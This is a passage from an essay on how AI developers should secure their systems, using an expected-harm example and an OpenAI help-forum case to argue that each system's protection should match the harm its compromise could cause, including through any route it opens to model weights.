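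Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance each year of taking over a developer's website tool. If the tool connects to nothing else and its files are worth $1 million, the expected harm is $50,000 a year, and the tool needs only ordinary security. Now suppose an intruder who controls the tool has a 1% chance of using it to reach the developer's well-protected model weights, which are worth $10 billion. That adds $100 million to the expected harm of each takeover and raises the yearly total to about $5 million. Nearly all of that harm comes from the connection, so the developer should cut the connection before improving anything else about the tool.

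A developer shouldn't have to secure every system to the highest standard. Guarding its blog as closely as its model weights would take staff away from protecting the weights. But a system that holds nothing secret may still give attackers a way into more sensitive systems. OpenAI presumably thought its forum gave no access to anything important. A developer should have to show that attackers can't use a neglected system to reach sensitive ones, and check again as models get better at finding such routes.

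These cases support a narrower rule than the slogan. A developer should protect each of its systems in proportion to the harm that could follow if that system were compromised, including harm through any other system it gives access to. The developer should judge whether that protection is enough against attackers as capable as the ones it warns others about. Under this rule, OpenAI didn't have to give its help forum the same defences as Astra, but it should have applied a year-old fix to the forum and given it a login that worked nowhere else.
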